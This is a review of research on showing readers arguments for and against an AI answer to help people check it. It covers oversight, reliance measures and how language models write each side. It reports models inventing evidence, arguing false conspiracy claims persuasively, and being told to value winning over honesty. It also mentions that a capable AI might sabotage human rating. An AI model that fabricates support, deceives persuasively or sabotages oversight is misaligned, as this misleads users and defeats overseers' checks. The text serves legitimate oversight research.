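# Arguments for and against an AI answer as an aid to human verification

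## What a two-sided presentation is and how its effect is measured

A two-sided presentation gives a reader the case for and against a claim or an AI answer. The usual alternative is a one-sided explanation, which only supports the AI's answer. Researchers compare the two because people often have to judge AI answers that they lack the expertise or time to check themselves. They then have little to rely on except the text on the screen, and fluent defences of right and wrong answers can look much alike.

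In AI safety, this subject is part of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call it "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. They worry that when developers train AI systems on human judgments, unreliable judgments can reward output that merely looks good.

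Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran a fact-checking study with 80 crowdworkers, using claims that other people had written to fool readers. For example, one true claim said that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The experimenters gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) ten passages from Wikipedia and asked whether the claim was true. ChatGPT gave a one-sided explanation, answering that the claim was true because Voyager 2, which flew past in August 1989, remains the only visitor and Neptune has 14 known moons.

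For the two-sided version, the experimenters asked the same model for one paragraph on why the claim is true and another on why it is false, and set them side by side. The supporting paragraph repeats the facts about Voyager 2 and the moons. The refuting paragraph wrongly infers from proposals for future missions that more than one spacecraft has already visited Neptune, and it wrongly treats 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". A reader who knows nothing about the planet can catch the second mistake with simple arithmetic. The format depends on the hope that arguments for the wrong side will often contain flaws of this kind.

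A critique points out possible errors in an answer without having to defend a rival answer. Si and colleagues did not test one, but a critique of the answer "true" might note that a passage about Voyager 2's flyby describes one visit and does not establish that there were no others. A critic can raise that doubt and still believe the claim. The model that wrote the refuting paragraph, however, was instructed to explain why the claim is false, which probably accounts for some of the bad reasoning. None of these displays allows the two sides to reply to each other, as they can in longer forms of debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge (a person or a model) decides which is right.

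### Two meanings of "contrastive explanation"

Si and colleagues call their side-by-side display a "contrastive explanation", a phrase that already had a different meaning in philosophy and cognitive science. There, it means an answer to the question "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) introduced AI researchers to this literature, with everyday examples such as why Elizabeth opened the door rather than the window.

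Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, use the phrase in this older sense. Their system recommends an exercise, predicts what an average person would have chosen instead, and explains only how the two choices differ. In an experiment with 628 people, participants who read these explanations became better at the task on their own than participants who read ordinary justifications, which the researchers call "unilateral", and their decisions were no less accurate. The experiment did not test two-sided presentation, because the explanations still justify the AI's choice and present the predicted human choice only as the option the reader should give up.

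Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes the same distinction. Miller argues that contrastive explanation supplies evidence that supports the recommendation and refutes the other options, so it doesn't help a reader who doubts the recommendation find out whether another option might be right. Miller instead proposes hypothesis-driven support, also called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option, usually without a recommendation. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, describe it the same way.

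A display is two-sided if it contains a case against the AI's own answer, and one-sided if every sentence supports that answer, however many alternatives it mentions. Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different output. Buçinca and colleagues note that these are harder to distinguish from contrastive explanations when there are only two possible answers.

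### Accuracy and reliance

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Overreliance is the more common error in experiments, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

Suppose an AI gives ten true-or-false answers, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven of the ten. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use this case to show how little one can learn from the number of acceptances alone. If the person rejects the three wrong answers, their accuracy is 100%. If they reject three right answers instead, it is 40%. If they reject two wrong answers and one right one, it is 80%, with an overreliance of 33% (one of the three wrong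 answers accepted) and an underreliance of 14% (one of the seven right answers rejected).

Some definitions don't capture this. Schoeffer and colleagues themselves define overreliance and underreliance by totals, so that a person overrelies when the share of answers they accept exceeds the AI's accuracy. By that standard, the person who scored 40% does not overrely. They accepted all three wrong answers, but they accepted 70% of the answers overall, which matches the AI's 70% accuracy. Counting individual decisions is more informative for judging a display.

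Researchers also differ over which decisions to count. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten looked only at the final decision, and ten asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then looked at whether they changed it. The argument for asking first is that when a person already agreed with the AI, nobody can tell whether reliance played any part, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. It defines overreliance as how often people in those cases switch to the AI's answer when that answer is wrong.

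The choice of measure can change the overreliance figure a great deal. Say the AI is wrong about 20 true-or-false claims, and a person working alone judges 12 of them correctly and 8 incorrectly. After seeing the AI's answers, the person abandons 3 of the 12 correct judgments and keeps the 8 incorrect ones. Overreliance is 55% (11 of 20) if we count all final decisions that match the AI's wrong answers, but 25% (3 of 12) if we count only switches from a correct judgment to a wrong one.

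Reliance is also hard to measure in two-sided presentations because many of them hide the AI's verdict, leaving the reader nothing to accept or reject. Jain and colleagues therefore sort the claims by whether the AI's underlying answer was right. They find overreliance where readers of a display do worse than unaided people on the claims the AI got wrong, and they measure underreliance by how often readers err on the claims it got right. This works for any display, but it uses the terms loosely, since a reader who errs on a claim the AI got right may have misread the evidence rather than distrusted the AI. Jain and colleagues add that an AI can reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence, in which case a reader who uses the evidence is not overrelying.

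### Calibration and the Brier score

A reader who is wrong but certain will act on the mistake instead of looking again or asking someone else, so some experiments ask for a probability as well as a verdict. A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. Someone who states 80% confidence in each of ten verdicts and gets five right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

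Calibration alone is a weak standard. If half the claims in a set are true, a person who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but has provided no information. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, penalises both vagueness and misplaced certainty, and lower is better. If a reader gives a true claim a 90% chance of being true and a false claim a 60% chance, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.6, and the score is the mean of their squares, 0.185. Answering "50%" throughout always gives 0.25. A reader who is 90% confident in every verdict but right only six times in ten scores 0.33, which is worse than answering "50%" throughout, even though 60% accuracy is better than chance. A display could therefore raise accuracy but worsen the Brier score, if it made readers more confident than their extra correct answers warranted.

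### The AI's own accuracy and the ranking of formats

The AI's answer to any claim is either right or wrong, so a reader's overall accuracy splits into two parts. If *a* is the AI's own accuracy, then:

overall accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

In the example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the person who scored 80% was right on six of the seven claims the AI got right and two of the three it got wrong (0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8). The first accuracy in the formula, 6/7, is one minus underreliance, and the second, 2/3, is one minus overreliance. This holds when there are two possible answers, the person sees the AI's answer, and the experimenters count final decisions.

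The formula matters because a format can help in one part and hurt in the other. Take a one-sided explanation with which readers are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, and a two-sided presentation for which the figures are 75% and 60%. These numbers are invented, though Si and colleagues found a trade-off of the same shape. Overall accuracy then depends on how good the AI is:

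| AI's own accuracy | One-sided explanation | Two-sided presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 73.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 67.5% |

On a test set where the AI is wrong half the time, readers score 7.5 points higher with the two-sided presentation. If the AI is right nine times in ten and readers' habits don't change, they score 10.5 points lower with it. The two formats produce equal scores when the AI's accuracy equals the gain on wrong answers divided by the sum of that gain and the loss on right answers. Here that is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or two thirds.

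Experimenters have good reason to use test sets with many AI errors, since an AI that is right 90% of the time offers few chances to observe overreliance. In consultancy, a comparison protocol in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, the assigned answer is usually wrong half the time. But a ranking of forms of assistance on such a set does not carry over to an AI that is mostly right. Jain and colleagues report that the most helpful form of assistance on their full set was not the most helpful on the hard part. Their AI correctly judged 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its confidence was lowest. An AI can still be mostly right on a set in which half the claims are true. Si and colleagues used such a set, and ChatGPT's one-sided answers were right 78% of the time.

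A study that reports the two accuracies separately lets others substitute their own value of *a*. The result is only an estimate, because readers may behave differently with a better or worse AI. For example, the experiment in *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that only offers analysis and one that plays devil's advocate. The analysis role reduced both overreliance and underreliance when the AI performed poorly, but this pattern did not hold when it performed well.

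### Three baselines

A format is worth reading only if people judge claims more accurately with it than without it. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, but unaided accuracy varies between studies and can rise with practice. Unaided raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were right 75.1% of the time as individuals and 80.6% by majority vote, and in a later round, after practice, individuals reached 82.7%. Researchers who compare this month's readers with a new display to last month's readers without it could therefore mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the display.

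The AI's accuracy on its own is a harder baseline to beat. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word complementarity for final decisions that are better than the AI's own. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read one-sided explanations did not reach it. Their accuracy was 74% and the AI's was 78%, so they would have done better to accept every answer. General scepticism does not beat this baseline either. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that on two-option tasks, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, a person who accepts less than 2*a* − 1 of its answers must do worse than the AI, however well they choose which answers to reject. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, that minimum is 80%.

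When the purpose is oversight, there may be reason to keep the person even if a format fails this test and removing them would be justified on accuracy alone. Jain and colleagues point out that a capable AI might sabotage the rating process, and a supervisor who suspects sabotage cannot settle the question by looking at the AI's past score.

The remaining baseline is a person given a one-sided explanation, and this comparison most directly tests the effect of adding the opposing case. But the two presentations seldom differ only in that respect. In the study by Si and colleagues, the one-sided explanation included the AI's verdict, while the two-sided presentation omitted it and gave readers two paragraphs instead of one. A difference between the two groups could come from the opposing arguments or from the missing verdict. Separating these would require another group that sees both cases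 and the verdict.

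## Why comparing two arguments can reveal the truth, and when it cannot

People often misjudge a question because they never seriously consider the opposite answer. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite: a corrective strategy for social judgment*, traced several biases to this failure. In two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality, they got participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more salient. In both experiments, this corrected bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A two-sided presentation works like those materials, since it shows readers an opposite possibility they might not have thought of.

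The same remedy reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against a number the experimenters supplied, and the number then influenced them less. An AI's answer may also act as an anchor. But the experts in this study came up with the counterarguments themselves, and someone who only reads a counterargument may think about it less.

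### Judging arguments and producing them

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and decide when to be persuaded. If so, people should be good at evaluating other people's arguments but poor at finding objections to their own views, since such objections don't help them persuade anyone. Presenting arguments on both sides would then give readers objections they might not find themselves and let them evaluate the arguments, which they should do well.

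In a 1979 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave people arguments for a new exam for final-year students. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others heard weak arguments, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. People whom the exam would affect found the strong arguments much more persuasive than the weak ones. In another study, nearly all mock jurors could find counterarguments to a verdict they had not chosen.

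Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people solve it alone, but they report 80% correct answers when people worked in groups. They call this pattern "truth wins", meaning that a member who understands the problem can convince the others. In transcripts, most people changed their minds only after others had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong, which suggests that they were not merely deferring.

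Showing a reader two fixed texts probably captures only part of this benefit. If 10% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a random group of five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them. Even if that person always persuaded the others, groups would succeed about 41% of the time. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from members correcting one another and combining partial insights, which cannot happen between two fixed texts.

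The pattern also applies to problems with a demonstrably correct answer, but group results on other tasks are mixed. A reader of the Neptune example can show that 14 is more than 13, but cannot show from the page alone how many spacecraft have visited Neptune.

### Competing advocates

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies when a decision maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision, assuming they can hide facts but cannot misstate them. A sophisticated decision maker may then need only one party, because they can draw conclusions from what that party leaves out. For example, if a seller won't mention a car's mileage, it is probably high. A naive decision maker learns only what the parties choose to reveal, and benefits from hearing parties with opposed interests.

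According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants the decision maker to know it. This condition always holds when there are two possible answers and an advocate for each. The result is encouraging for readers who cannot check an AI's answer, because they are much like the naive decision maker. However, it assumes that advocates cannot say false things, and language models can. Supporters of AI debate rely on a weaker assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

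*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason to use two advocates, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends. A decision maker hires people to look for reasons for and against a change. The evidence they find is hard to verify in a contract, so their pay has to depend on the decision. If a single investigator finds one reason for the change and one against it, things stay as they were, just as if the search had found nothing. The investigator therefore has little incentive to look for both. Using two advocates avoids this problem because each is rewarded when the decision favours their side.

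Suppose each search takes 1 unit of effort and finds evidence half the time. An advocate wins only by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which has a probability of 1/4, so a reward worth 4 units for winning just makes up for the effort of searching. This theory explains how to get people to gather evidence, but it explains little about how well a reader will weigh that evidence afterwards. Nobody pays a language model this way, but instructing it to argue one side similarly forces it to look for points it could otherwise leave out.

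Adding an opponent can also do harm. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who cannot lie but must pay to disclose evidence, for instance in lawyers' fees. In an invented example, a party wants the decision maker to consider a claim likely. Its evidence would put her estimate at 60%, whereas silence would leave it at 50%. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 8 percentage points, the party discloses, for a net gain of 2 points.

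An opponent with evidence of their own can make the party disclose less. The party believes its own evidence, so it expects any further evidence to move the decision maker's estimate towards 60% on average, even if it stays silent. If it expects an average estimate of 53% after staying silent, disclosure gains it only 7 points at a cost of 8, so it stays silent. The decision maker gains the opponent's evidence but loses some of what she would have heard before, and Kartik and colleagues show that she can end up worse off overall. An additional party makes the others disclose more if hiding evidence is the costly option, and doesn't change what they disclose if neither option has a cost. A language model can state one more fact at almost no cost, so this problem is probably more serious for litigation than for AI-written arguments.

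### The cost of checking

Opposing arguments don't help a reader who doesn't compare them. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance on AI as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

They tested this in five studies, asking 731 people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time on their own. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

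The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares. On 50 × 50 mazes, which take much more effort to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the route out as directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

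Participants also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, they could give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These results may not carry over to text. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a similar design with questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage, but they stopped early because the effect did not appear to be large. They suspect that even their hard version, with five paragraphs, was easy to skim. Also, none of the mazes came with a case for a rival exit. An opposing case gives people more to read, so on the cost-benefit account it should reduce overreliance only if it exposes errors faster than readers could find them without it. The comparison of 14 moons with "more than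 13" does that, as the blue line did in the maze, but a paragraph citing a source the reader would have to look up does not.

### A signal-detection model

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, and it can be used to estimate how much a second argument could help. The model here is only an illustration, and its value of *d* was chosen for convenience, not taken from an experiment.

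Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them true, and the reader knows nothing about the subject. The strength of an argument is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for false answers and *d* for true ones. The strengths of the two arguments are independent, and the reader perceives them without error. If *d* = 1, the average argument for a true answer is stronger than 84% of the arguments for false ones. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*.

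A reader who sees both arguments and picks the stronger one is right whenever the argument for the true answer is stronger. The difference in strength between the true answer's argument and the false one's has mean *d* and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the reader is right with probability Φ(*d*/√2), which is Φ(0.71) = 0.76 when *d* = 1.

A reader who sees only one argument, for an answer that is equally likely to be true or false, does best to accept the answer if the argument's strength is above *d*/2, halfway between the two averages. The probability that this cutoff classifies an argument correctly is Φ(*d*/2), whether the answer is true or false. With *d* = 1, accuracy is therefore Φ(0.5) = 0.69, so seeing the second argument adds about seven percentage points.

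The gain is larger if the two arguments share qualities unrelated to the truth. For example, a fluent language model makes both sides sound better. A reader who sees only one argument may mistake fluency for a sign of truth, but it cancels out when the reader compares two. If the correlation between the two strengths is 0.5, the variance of their difference falls from 2 to 1, and a reader who compares the arguments is right with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. A reader with one argument is still right with probability 0.69.

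Now suppose the reader also learns the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer gives an accuracy of 0.80. Comparing the arguments while ignoring the AI's answer still gives 0.76, so this reader would do better to skip the arguments and trust the AI.

The best method combines the odds that the AI is right, judged before reading the arguments, with the difference in the arguments' strength. Let *D* be the strength of the argument for the AI's answer minus the strength of the argument against it. *D* has variance 2, and its mean is *d* if the AI is right and −*d* if it is wrong. Before reading, the odds that the AI is right are 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two normal densities, which simplifies to e^(*dD*). The reader should accept the AI's answer when 4e^(*dD*) is greater than 1. If *d* = 1, the threshold for *D* is −ln 4, or −1.39,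 so the reader should overrule the AI only if the opposing argument is stronger by at least 1.39 standard deviations.

When the AI is right, this reader accepts its answer with probability Φ((1.39 + 1)/√2) = 0.954. When the AI is wrong, the reader overrules it with probability Φ((−1.39 + 1)/√2) = 0.392. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.954 + 0.2 × 0.392 = 0.84.

For a fair comparison, a reader who sees only the argument for the AI's answer should also be able to use the AI's 80% record. By the same reasoning, this reader's cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 1.39 = −0.89, which gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.970 + 0.2 × 0.188 = 0.81.

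| What the reader does (*d* = 1, AI right 80% of the time) | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every AI answer | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Judges one argument for the AI's answer, using its record | 81% | 81% | 3% |
| Compares two arguments, ignoring the AI's answer | 76% | 24% | 24% |
| Compares two arguments, using the AI's answer and record | 84% | 61% | 5% |

The most accurate of the four readers still accepts 61% of the AI's wrong answers. The reader who accepts the fewest wrong answers is the least accurate, because they also reject many right ones. A display that hides the AI's verdict pushes people towards this reader's method. If the AI is fairly accurate, that could lower people's accuracy more than the opposing argument raises it.

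The 84% figure also depends on the assumption that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the strength of the arguments. If the AI tends to be wrong on questions where the false answer is easy to argue for, the argument against its answer will be weakest just when the reader needs it. That seems likely when one language model both answers the question and writes the arguments, as in the study by Si and colleagues.

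### When true answers are not easier to argue for

The benefit of comparing two arguments depends on true answers being easier to argue for, and on readers being able to tell which argument is stronger. Suppose readers misjudge the strength of each argument by a random amount that varies as much as the arguments themselves do. The variance of the difference in perceived strength then doubles from 2 to 4. With *d* = 1, a reader who compares two arguments is right with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69, no better than a reader who judges strength perfectly but sees only one argument. Readers who already favour one answer may also weigh the arguments unevenly, which adds bias to the random error.

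If *d* = 0, arguments for true and false answers are equally strong on average, and picking the stronger one is no better than tossing a coin. This could happen when both sides cite facts that the reader cannot check. A reader who knew that *d* was 0 would ignore the arguments and be right 80% of the time by accepting the AI's answers. A reader who wrongly assumed that *d* was 1 would overrule the AI whenever the opposing argument seemed stronger by 1.39. They would reject 16% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones, and their accuracy would fall to 70%.

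If *d* is negative, false answers get the stronger arguments. This can happen when the truth is technical or surprising while the false answer fits common sense, or when the advocate for the false answer invents evidence that the other side cannot match. Comparing arguments then makes the reader less accurate, because it amplifies the difference in strength between arguments for true and false answers. With *d* = −1, a reader who trusts the stronger of two arguments is right 24% of the time, compared with 31% for a reader who judges one argument.

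| *d* | One argument, no AI record | Two arguments, no AI record | Two arguments with the AI's answer, reader assumes *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| −1 | 31% | 24% | 50% |

Accepting every answer from the AI would give 80% in all three rows.

The value of *d* depends on the questions, the readers and whoever writes the arguments. A more capable language model will probably argue better for both true and false answers, so *d* could rise or fall as models improve. Experimenters can estimate *d* by giving readers pairs of arguments, without a verdict, on questions the readers know nothing about. If readers choose the true answer 76% of the time, *d* is about 1; at 60%, *d* is about 0.36.

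## Writing and laying out both cases with a language model

The way a designer gets a language model to write the arguments affects how much stronger the arguments for true answers are. The designer has to choose the two positions, find source passages, prompt for each case, check the results, make their style similar, put them in order and decide whether to show the AI's own answer. Mistakes in these steps can make the false case look stronger than it is, or leave the reader with only one real case.

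### The two positions and their sources

The opposing position can simply negate a claim, as in the study by Si and colleagues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two positions written out in full. In one item, one side argued that US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the other argued that it focused on exploratory research. Each side also had to stay consistent with a broader position, in this case that supersonic aircraft had existed or that they had not. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit vague wording to express the same view in different words.

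Si and colleagues used a search program to pick the ten Wikipedia paragraphs most relevant to each claim. They then had ChatGPT write from these passages instead of from memory, which researchers call grounding. This raised the accuracy of its one-sided answers from 59.5% to 78.0%. But for 18.5% of the claims, the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, and ChatGPT's accuracy on those was 67.6%, compared with 80.4% on the rest. ChatGPT's two-sided answers drew on the same passages, so they lacked the same evidence.

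A search can also find far more sources for one side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, staged debates about COVID-19 claims between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found plenty of sources for the true side, but for the false side they often had to search unreliable sites or look further down the results. This imbalance is evidence about the claim, and a display that gives each side the same number of citations hides it. Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o expand the search snippets into longer texts. They took care to keep these accurate, but a "source" expanded this way may contain something the original page does not.

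### Getting the model to argue the false side

Si and colleagues requested each paragraph in a separate prompt, such as "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true". Sometimes the model argued for the opposite side from the one requested, stating that the claim was true when asked to refute it, or false when asked to support it. In other cases, a paragraph gave the requested verdict but included details that undermined it. One false claim described the only verified original sled prop from *Citizen Kane*. The supporting paragraph said the claim was true, but a reader noticed that both paragraphs mentioned more than one sled. Agreement between the two sides accounted for 26.9% of the reasons readers gave for their verdicts.

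Later prompts are designed to prevent concessions. Rahman and colleagues' prompt for a single advocate has the model restate its assigned position, plan its argument in text that the reader never sees, and then write the argument with citations and within a word limit. The plan includes a reminder not to concede and a selection of the most useful sources. They also tell the model that its primary objective is winning, "not absolute honesty". In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) simply forbade their models to concede.

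How often models concede depends on the model and the question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 try to persuade people of assigned answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where their answer was false, and in only 1 of the 1,467 where it was true. Almost half of the concessions came from one question, on which the model had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. About a fifth of the concessions came in the model's first message, so a model that wrote only one paragraph on each of these questions might concede in 1% to 2% of the cases where its answer was false.

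GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 still conceded in 4.6% of its false-side conversations on the remaining ones. Some models never argued for their assigned answer at all, and searching for explicit concessions caught only about 30% of those cases.

In this experiment, concessions were more than 100 times as common on the false side as on the true side, so a concession gives the reader a very strong clue that the side is false. A prompt that forbids concessions removes this clue. A designer could instead let the model report that it found no good case, and show the reader that report.

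### Invented support

One false claim in the study by Si and colleagues was that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and ranks third in Major League Baseball history, with 2,326 wins as a manager. Torre ranks fifth, as the refuting paragraph explained. In the supporting paragraph, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia as evidence that he ranks third, inventing that detail but keeping the accurate ones around it. The refuting paragraph also cited Wikipedia, and readers of the two-sided display did not see the passages. Readers who didn't know baseball therefore couldn't tell from the page which rank was right, and some readers believed the wrong one.

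A designer can catch this kind of error by comparing every factual statement with the passage it relies on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. A second model with web access rated the accuracy of 95,707 claims from three of the paper's studies. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its relevant, checkable claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one.

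The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of false claims fell to 5.9%, and the conversations raised belief by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale instead of 11.9. The arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, its arguments still had 64% of their earlier effect.

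Some of the remaining effect probably came from true facts that the model selected or combined in a misleading way. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study. Checking each statement separately does not catch misleading selections or combinations, and people find them hard to identify. When two researchers on the study by Jones and colleagues labelled conversations independently, their agreement on misleading statements was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The median for the other labels was 0.62.

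### How persuasive the false case can be

A model can also argue a false case so well that readers find it about as convincing as the true one. Jones and colleagues analysed 677 conversations in which a model argued against a person's initial answer and the model's past accuracy gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The model persuaded the person 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. They estimate that this gap was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their initial answer, but only about 1 point for people who were 50% confident. People who need help checking an AI answer will often be in the less confident group.

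Costello and colleagues also compared four newer models, which they allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
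| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When arguing against the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude and Grok were about as persuasive for the theories, which were mostly false, as against them. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and raised belief the most, so removing false statements may not be enough to weaken a false case. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, so a two-sided display it wrote might contain two versions of the same case.

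In both experiments, people heard from only one advocate, and the prompts allowed the models to lie. A false case would probably be less persuasive if people also heard the opposing case, or if the prompt were stricter about lying.

### One error in both cases

One question Jones and colleagues used was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. While arguing for the right answer, GPT-5 repeatedly got the scale wrong, for example making Mount Everest about 0.15 mm tall when the correct scaled height is about 0.04 mm. If the same model wrote both cases, the wrong figure could appear in each. Readers would then see a disagreement about what the figure implies, but nothing to suggest that the figure is wrong.

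Readers may treat a point as settled when both cases agree on it. But if one model wrote both cases from the same passages, their agreement is not independent evidence. Using a different model for each case, or searching separately for each, makes a shared error less likely. Checking the cases only against their source passages will not reveal errors in the passages themselves.

### What the arguments are evidence of

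Neither case records how the model reached its own answer. Si and colleagues got ChatGPT's verdict from a third prompt, and the model wrote both a supporting and a refuting paragraph whatever that verdict was. At least one of the paragraphs therefore cannot describe the model's reasons for its verdict. The paragraph that agrees with the verdict may not describe them either, since Si and colleagues would have asked for it even if the verdict had been the opposite.

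A reader can't tell which side a model favours from how well it writes each case. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues identified the positions four models consistently took on 145 mostly moral questions, then had the models argue both sides in debates. Another model rated the arguments a model made against its own position as clearer, more relevant and better supported than those it made for it. Yet models won more often when they defended their own position.

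The two cases provide evidence about the claim. If either one points to a passage that settles the question, that passage counts as evidence whatever the model's own answer was. The strength of a case is weaker evidence, because it also depends on how well the model can argue for something false.

### Length and tone

A word limit stops one case from looking better supported just because it is longer. Carro and colleagues set limits of about 200 words per turn in 2025 and 100 in 2026, when they also had human readers whose attention they wanted to keep.

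Tone is harder to match between the two cases. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, models arguing for false answers more often began by acknowledging the other person's view, with something like "I get why you'd think that, but". They also used less mathematics and fewer appeals to general principles such as scientific laws. Flattery in the first message was the only opening tactic that predicted success, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so they cannot say that it caused people to agree.

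Asking the model for an impersonal style in both cases would remove the flattery and the sympathetic openings. The mathematics should stay, because a calculation often shows that an answer is right. Padding a thin case to the full word limit is a mistake because it suggests more evidence than there is.

### The order of the cases

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the first or the last argument has more influence. Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman (2016), in *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation*, describe an early study by Lund in which the first side had more influence, and one by Cromwell in which the second did when both sides were strong. In their own experiment, 32 students read four arguments for and four against each of two topics, compulsory voting and genetic engineering in food. Students with weaker verbal skills were swayed more by whichever side came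 last, while order made no difference to those with stronger skills. Participants could not return to an earlier page, so the effect may be smaller when both cases stay on the screen. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes research in which physicians' diagnoses also depended on order, changing with whether they saw laboratory results or examination findings first.

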